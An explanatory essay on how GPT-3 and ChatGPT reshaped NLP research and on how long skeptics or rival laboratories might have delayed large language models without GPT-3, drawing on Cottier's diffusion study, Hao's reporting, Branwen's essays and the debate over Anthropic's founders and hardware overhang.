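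For many other researchers, the effect of ChatGPT was sudden. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Quanta Magazine that problems that a large share of researchers were working on "just disappeared" in a day. At a major NLP conference a week later, he heard someone ask whether it would be the last one. Thomas McCoy said that a rival paper can normally make one project pointless, but ChatGPT did this to entire types of research. Some doctoral students formed support groups. Dugan knew nobody who quit, but he noticed some "quiet quitting".

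Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist at Princeton, first encountered ChatGPT when a student handed her a paper with her name on it and asked her some questions about it. She leafed through it, and it all looked like something she would write. The student then laughed and told her that ChatGPT had written it. The imitation was good, but the story also supports the warning in "Stochastic Parrots" about readers who trust fluent text, since Fellbaum had only a few minutes and assumed the paper was real.

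Some researchers changed direction without changing their minds. Days after the conference, Rajani's manager at the AI company Hugging Face told her that the company had dismissed some of its research team and that the rest would work on either pretraining models or training them to follow instructions. She could keep her job by picking one. A graduate student whose dissertation topic had become trivial also had to find a new one, whatever they thought about meaning or general intelligence. The field's rapid turn toward large language models is therefore strong evidence that the models were useful, but much weaker evidence that researchers had come to believe in the scaling hypothesis.

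Some NLP researchers were unmoved by GPT-3. Rogers said she was not concerned because she didn't think anyone had solved language, and Bender still calls the shift to chatbots "a dead end". In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues (2024) accept that many in the field were in an "existential crisis" but compare it to the situation in 2005, when very large statistical models transformed machine translation. They argue that gaps in computing power are temporary, and that good data and realistic tests are still scarce. Potts pointed to a change in the questions researchers study. He used to work on whether a sentence expressed a positive or a negative emotion, but hardly anyone was asking that question by 2025.

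## Whether skeptics would have delayed adoption without GPT-3

Language models might have spread more slowly if OpenAI had never shown what GPT-3 could do, but the length of any delay would depend on whether adoption means laboratories paying to train large models, researchers using them in their work, or the public using products such as ChatGPT. Different people made these decisions, sometimes years apart.

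Skeptics could have caused a long delay only under certain conditions:

- They controlled the money for large experiments, or could sway the people who did.
- No other laboratory would have kept enlarging its models anyway.
- Nobody else would have given an equally convincing demonstration soon afterward.

Whether skeptics would have delayed adoption without GPT-3 can only be inferred from who controlled funding, what rival laboratories were already doing, and how quickly they reacted to GPT-3.

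### Who paid for large models

Academic skeptics had very little control over the money. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her history of OpenAI that doctoral students at MIT and Stanford considered ten chips a luxury, and that a model counted as large-scale if it was trained on a few dozen. For GPT-3, Dario Amodei wanted to use ten thousand at once, on a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver. Many researchers at OpenAI doubted that this would work, and some wanted to enlarge the models more gradually. The support of Sutskever, Brockman and Sam Altman was enough for Amodei to go ahead and build GPT-3 despite these doubts.

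Only skeptics who ran laboratories or approved investments could have stopped a large model. According to Hao, Bill Gates was the last holdout when Microsoft was considering investing in OpenAI. He wanted a system that could digest books and answer questions about them, and OpenAI's video game program and robotic hand did not impress him. In April 2019 a few of OpenAI's researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged GPT-2, which persuaded him just enough for the deal to go ahead. If the demonstration had gone badly, OpenAI might not have had the computers to train GPT-3.

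Demis Hassabis, who runs the large laboratory DeepMind, was a skeptic. UX Magazine's *The Infinity Machine*, an excerpt from Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book, says that DeepMind's founding business plan called the idea that "language is intelligence expressed" influential but mistaken. Hassabis used to ask himself how much someone would know after reading all of Wikipedia. He thought such a reader would know a lot, but probably not that a dropped glass will smash, or what it feels like to lift one. He also assumed that human behavior was too varied for any collection of text to capture. He would have expected a pathetic result from a model trained on the roughly 14 trillion words on the internet.

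Hassabis now calls language models "unreasonably effective" and says he misjudged how much grounding language contains. He thinks models also get some grounding from the people who give them feedback. That feedback may help explain ChatGPT's abilities, but it can't explain GPT-3's, because GPT-3 wasn't trained on human feedback.

His doubts resembled Bender and Koller's but did not come from their paper. DeepMind's business plan was about ten years older than the paper, and he traces his view to neuroscience and to the difficulty 1990s AI programs had in connecting words to images. So academic NLP probably had little influence on the skeptics who controlled budgets, and if they had delayed scaling, they would have done so for their own reasons.

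Hao reports that GPT-3 impressed some researchers at Facebook, who asked for the resources to build something similar. The leadership was not interested, and LeCun disliked OpenAI's approach. The researchers put together computing power on their own initiative, and in May 2022 the company, by then called Meta, released a model of the same size as GPT-3. This suggests that skeptical leaders could slow a laboratory down by a year or two but could not easily stop it. However, these researchers already knew that GPT-3 worked, and might not have tried otherwise.

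Companies also did not need most researchers' approval to scale up language models. In May 2022 Branwen wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that scaling was "still a minority paradigm", and that the overwhelming majority of deep learning researchers had no interest in it. By then several companies had trained models larger than GPT-3.

### Cottier's study of GPT-3's successors

The most careful study of how other developers caught up is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier completed in late 2022. He made detailed case studies of nine models, including GPT-3. Seven fitted his definition of "GPT-3-like", meaning dense networks trained to predict the next token using at least 10²³ arithmetic operations, about a third of GPT-3's total. The other two were clearly weaker. The project took around 500 hours. Cottier read what the developers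 had published and interviewed or emailed about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

Cottier's dates are more reliable than his explanations. He warns that many of his figures could be several times too high or too low, and that he was generalizing from a few cases in one narrow field.

| Event | Date | Months after the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind finishes training Gopher | December 2020 | 7 |
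| Naver, a South Korean company, announces HyperCLOVA | May 2021 | 12 |
| DeepMind publishes Gopher | December 2021 | 18 |
| Meta releases OPT-175B | May 2022 | 23 |

Gopher had 280 billion parameters. When DeepMind announced it, Fortune (2021) reported that it was significantly more accurate than earlier large models on many tasks, especially questions about specialized subjects, and about equal to them in logical reasoning and mathematics. OPT-175B was an attempt to copy GPT-3, and it scored about 2 percent lower on average across 14 benchmarks. It was the first model of this kind whose parameters outside researchers could download, although they had to apply. The 7 months are therefore the time DeepMind needed to have a better model of its own, and the 23 months are the time researchers elsewhere waited for one whose parameters they could examine.

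Neither figure shows how long the field would have taken without GPT-3, because both teams knew about it.

Cottier concluded that computing power was the main obstacle for most would-be imitators, followed by engineering skill. He estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a range of $5 million to $33 million, and that the total was $49 million including trial runs and early experiments. He was 85 percent confident that no university, volunteer group or government laboratory had built a model like GPT-3 alone in the two years after its release. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, tried to replicate GPT-3 with free computing from the company CoreWeave but ended up with a model of 20 billion parameters.

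Google and DeepMind already had the chips, engineers and data. In Cottier's view, they lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 are very useful and that the benefits of scale are predictable. This lack of insight is the only obstacle in his account that skepticism could have affected much. A university that could not afford to build GPT-3 would not have built it even if all its professors had believed in scaling.

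His ranking of what sped up imitation fits this account. He put publicity about GPT-3's abilities first, ahead of donated computing and free software for training large models. But he was very uncertain whether the publicity affected the leading developers, and he could not separate its effect from the effects of the paper or private knowledge about GPT-3.

### When DeepMind began work on Gopher

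If DeepMind was already building a very large language model before May 2020, GPT-3 can't have been the reason it started. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper that introduced Gopher, says that the final training run took 920 hours in November and December 2020. But Geoffrey Irving, the paper's last author, told Cottier that colleagues had started scaling up language models soon after he joined DeepMind in October 2019. They wanted models that people could communicate with, for research on AI safety. He also said that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

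DeepMind therefore began at least some of this work months before GPT-3 appeared. That weakens the case for GPT-3's influence, but by how much depends on how large a model the team would otherwise have been allowed to train, since a project can exist for a long time without getting 38 days on a large cluster of chips. Irving's remark suggests that GPT-3 helped the project get support, and Hao reports that DeepMind gave this research more resources after GPT-3.

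DeepMind's early start also depended partly on OpenAI. Irving had led safety research at OpenAI before moving to DeepMind. Hao writes that Irving brought with him a memo arguing for the benefits of scaling language models and circulated it soon after he arrived. DeepMind would still have had Irving and his memo if the GPT-3 paper had not existed, but it might not have had either without OpenAI.

Gopher's dates also undermine Branwen's argument, made in October 2020, that the absence of published rivals to GPT-3 was a sign that other laboratories did not believe in scaling. DeepMind began Gopher's final training run the following month and kept the model to itself for a year after finishing it, so its 2020 publications understated how seriously it took scale. Irving told Cottier that DeepMind withheld Gopher's code, data and parameters to limit the spread of things that could cause harm, and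 Cottier guesses that it delayed the paper for the same reason.

### Conviction and proof of possibility

Branwen argued that the delay would have been long because rivals had the means to build GPT-3 but lacked the conviction. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he pointed out that Google and DeepMind had the hardware, budgets and people, and that the cost was trivial next to what they had spent on Go programs or self-driving cars. He thought they lacked "the courage of their convictions", which money could not supply. The essay also quotes Sutskever, who said much the same about neural networks in general. He thought the ideas were available, and that people needed data, computation and the conviction that combining them would work.

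The mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom the essay also quotes, had made a related argument about the atomic bomb. He thought the most important secret about the bomb was that it could be built. He wrote that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it, and that competent laboratories anywhere could then do the rest within a few years.

Together these arguments imply that GPT-3's greatest effect was to prove that such a model was possible. Without that proof, capable laboratories might have spent years on other things. Some of Cottier's estimates support Wiener, because they suggest that OpenAI's published training settings for GPT-3 helped imitators much less than knowing that the approach worked. Cottier thinks that having such settings saves an imitator only about 8 percent of the computation, and EleutherAI saved perhaps a month by copying them.

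But the comparison with the bomb exaggerates how much was secret. An atomic bomb either explodes or doesn't, whereas every larger language model before GPT-3 had given some evidence that the next one would be better. GPT-2 and OpenAI's published scaling laws both provided such evidence, so rivals needed less proof than the scientists Wiener described.

Companies were also already spending a lot on large models. The largest well-known language model grew about elevenfold in a year, from 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019 to 17 billion in February 2020. At that rate, the largest would have had about 190 billion by February 2021, nine months after the GPT-3 paper. This extrapolates from only a few models, and the next step would have cost far more than the last. But training Meena, a chatbot Google announced in January 2020, had already taken about a third as much computation as training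 GPT-3. Having spent that much on a chatbot, Google might well have spent three times as much within a year or two.

Iulia Turc, who worked on language models at Google, told Cottier that somebody else would inevitably have reached GPT-3's scale, though she couldn't guess when. She said Google clearly had the resources before OpenAI did, but she was not sure it would have been a priority. She found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising. Another researcher, who had trained large models at an AI safety laboratory, told Cottier that various groups were building larger models every few months but that "it wasn't obviously clear to everyone that scale was the main ingredient".

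Branwen wrote in 2020 that few organizations were likely to change their research philosophy because of GPT-3, let alone start an arms race. Two years later, in an online discussion, he said that DeepMind and Google Brain had both "moved enormously towards scaling", DeepMind fairly quickly and Google perhaps more slowly. He thought Facebook was grudgingly accepting scaling because its researchers needed it to get results worth publishing. In October 2025 he added a note to the essay, answering "Roughly, yes" to the question of whether GPT-3 would set off an arms race to build far larger systems.

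His revised view weakens his original argument. If only conviction was missing, two of the largest laboratories gained it within about two years of a single result. People who changed their minds that quickly might also have done so after a different result.

### Estimates of the delay

Cottier tried to work out how early GPT-3 was. He asked when experts in early 2020 would have expected a model trained with that much computation, and he combined three answers. The average growth in training computation pointed to about 25 months after GPT-3's actual publication. A calculation that allowed for the most expensive models running well ahead of the average gave 2 months. The researcher from the AI safety laboratory, whose remark he also used as evidence, suggested about a year. He gave these weights of 30, 50 and 20 percent:

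0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

The range around this figure is 5 to 17 months, though Cottier says it should probably be wider. The result depends heavily on judgment. The 25 months is an average of five trend lines, one of which does not reach GPT-3's level of computation until October 2026. Without that line, the overall estimate falls to about 9 months. The trend for the most expensive models alone suggests that GPT-3 was hardly early.

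How early GPT-3 appeared is a separate question from how much it sped up other laboratories. Cottier's best guess is that it moved Google's and DeepMind's work on scaling forward by 6 months, with a range of 1 to 18. He lowered his estimate from 11 months partly because of what Turc said and partly because the leading laboratories had become more interested in language models since 2018. He kept the range wide because he knew almost nothing about what either laboratory had been planning.

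People have published other estimates, but they are about different missing events.

| Estimated delay | What is missing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (1 to 18) before another developer finds GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws | Publication of OpenAI's papers on both | Cottier's trends and interviews |
| 6 months (1 to 18) in Google's and DeepMind's work on scaling | GPT-3 | Cottier's trends and interviews |
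| About a year in other laboratories' work | GPT-3 | One researcher's impression |
| At least a few years before a product like ChatGPT | OpenAI itself | A guess by a critic of Anthropic |

None of these is a measurement. They don't necessarily conflict, because removing a whole company takes away much more than removing one model. Only the last suggests a delay of several years, and it has the least evidence.

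Falling costs are another reason to expect a fairly short delay, at least among laboratories. Rethink Priorities puts OPT-175B's final training run at $1.7 million, a seventh of its estimate for GPT-3 two years earlier. Nvidia had announced the newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient, before the GPT-3 paper came out. Some of the savings came from methods and software that other developers published after GPT-3, so the cost would have fallen less without GPT-3. Even so, a model of this size would probably have cost a few million dollars by 2022. A determined team could have paid for that without getting approval for an unusually large investment, and skeptical executives would have found it far harder to block than a $50 million project.

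### The paper, public access and ChatGPT

"Without GPT-3" can mean that OpenAI never published the paper, never let outsiders use the model, or never built ChatGPT on its successors. Each change would probably have delayed adoption by a different group.

The paper mattered most to the laboratories, whose researchers could read the graphs and had the computers to test the idea. It attracted little attention elsewhere. For about six weeks after it appeared, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 percent of their later peak. This was partly deliberate, as OpenAI staff told the researcher Toby Shevlane that they had delayed the paper and written it to avoid hype.

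GPT-3 drew much more attention once OpenAI began letting selected outsiders use it in the summer of 2020. Searches for it peaked in the week of July 19. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets that mentioned GPT-3 between July 12 and 22. The rate rose from almost none to about 900 tweets every three hours around July 20, and the most popular tweets showed GPT-3 writing working software. If OpenAI had published the paper but kept the model to itself, Google and DeepMind would still have known the main result. Adoption would have been delayed longer among academic researchers than at those companies, because several academics changed their minds only after trying the model.

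Access to a company's model still did not give researchers a model of their own to study. Cottier estimates that about 1,000 people could have qualified to download OPT-175B, many times the number who had worked on the core teams of the models he studied. Soon afterward, a large volunteer collaboration released BLOOM, which anyone could download. The collaboration had received €3 million worth of computing from French research agencies. Both projects would have had less reason to exist without GPT-3 as a target.

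The public mostly ignored language models until ChatGPT. In an interview with Ezra Klein, reposted as *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*, Amodei recalled "surprisingly little public attention" in 2021 and 2022, although several companies kept training better models. He began to wonder whether he had been right about the technology but wrong about its practical value. GPT-3 was available for more than two years before ChatGPT without leading to wide public use, so public adoption probably depended less on when GPT-3 appeared than on when someone offered a convenient product.

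ChatGPT also changed how much companies were willing to spend. Hao reports that after GPT-3, Jeff Dean urged Google to pool its computing power for one giant model, but its leaders did not agree until ChatGPT made them fear for the business. Google then merged its AI research group with DeepMind. Mark Zuckerberg came to regret staying out, and Chinese companies that had treated large models as one research topic among many began funding them seriously. Hao concludes that before ChatGPT, no company besides OpenAI invested in scaling without reservation.

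This can be reconciled with Cottier's count of nine GPT-3-like models from other developers before OPT-175B, including Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, because the two describe different levels of commitment. Most of the models in Cottier's study needed between $1 million and $10 million of computing, which a large company can spend on research without changing its plans. After ChatGPT, companies reorganized around language models and spent billions. It seems that GPT-3 hastened the research projects and ChatGPT hastened the much larger investments.

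Branwen now also gives ChatGPT much of the credit. In May 2022 he predicted that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let people use their models directly. In later notes to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* he calls this his most important wrong prediction and says ChatGPT created a "Sputnik moment" that panicked the companies into dropping their caution. He suggests that otherwise the moment might have come with GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 3. Those models came out about 4 and 15 months after ChatGPT, so the delay might have been roughly that long, or longer if their developers had released them later without ChatGPT's success.

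Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that the company delayed Claude's release by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to be the one to "kick off a race". So even without ChatGPT, a second laboratory could have shown the public something similar, though Anthropic might have held Claude back for longer. In March 2023, Anthropic explained that it had begun to release Claude because the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed. ChatGPT was a large part of the reason the gap had narrowed.

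### GPT-3's makers and Anthropic

Amodei told Klein that he led the development of GPT-3 with the team that later left to join Anthropic. He founded the company in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). Most of its founders also worked on the 2020 scaling laws paper. They left OpenAI partly over safety, so their critics ask whether they made the danger worse by speeding up the field.

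The founders' defense begins with Amodei's reasoning at OpenAI, where Hao reports that he wanted to scale language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. He reasoned that a large lead would give OpenAI time to make its models safe before less careful competitors caught up. He also wanted models that could hold a real conversation about human values, because his team was studying how to train AI from people's feedback and had so far tested its method on simple simulated tasks.

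Critics reply that this plan depended on secrecy, and that OpenAI published its methods and soon sold access to GPT-3. Amodei had not intended GPT-3 to be released so early, but competitors could already learn from his team's papers which research to pursue. The critics also say that he added another company to the race by founding Anthropic. One guesses that Anthropic's existence sped up the whole field by three to five months, mostly because competition led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. Amodei's account of holding back Claude, which he said had "real commercial consequences", is evidence of restraint, but it doesn't answer the criticism about GPT-3, which was released earlier.

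Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback at OpenAI, has defended the early scaling by arguing that if developers had held back while chips kept getting cheaper, someone could later have scaled up very suddenly, leaving society less time to react. People call this a hardware overhang. He thinks in hindsight that the effect was real and that avoiding it probably did more good than the extra safety research slower progress would have allowed. His critics answer that using more chips also leads manufacturers to make more of them, and that anyone in a race could give the same excuse.

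The overhang argument bears on how long the delay would have lasted, as well as on whether it would have been desirable. If laboratories had waited two years to build something like GPT-3, they would not necessarily have stayed two years behind. Chips would have become cheaper in the meantime, so laboratories could have skipped some intermediate model sizes. A late start might have delayed the models of 2021 by much more than those of 2026.

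If, as Cottier estimates, GPT-3 brought rivals forward by only six months, its makers did less harm than their critics say, but they also gained less time for safety than Amodei had hoped. The critics' best reply is that Cottier considered removing only a model or its papers, not the people who believed in scaling. Irving took the idea to DeepMind before GPT-3 was public, and the team behind GPT-3 took it to Anthropic. Removing that small group might have caused a much longer delay, because the laboratories would have lost several of their strongest advocates of scaling at once.
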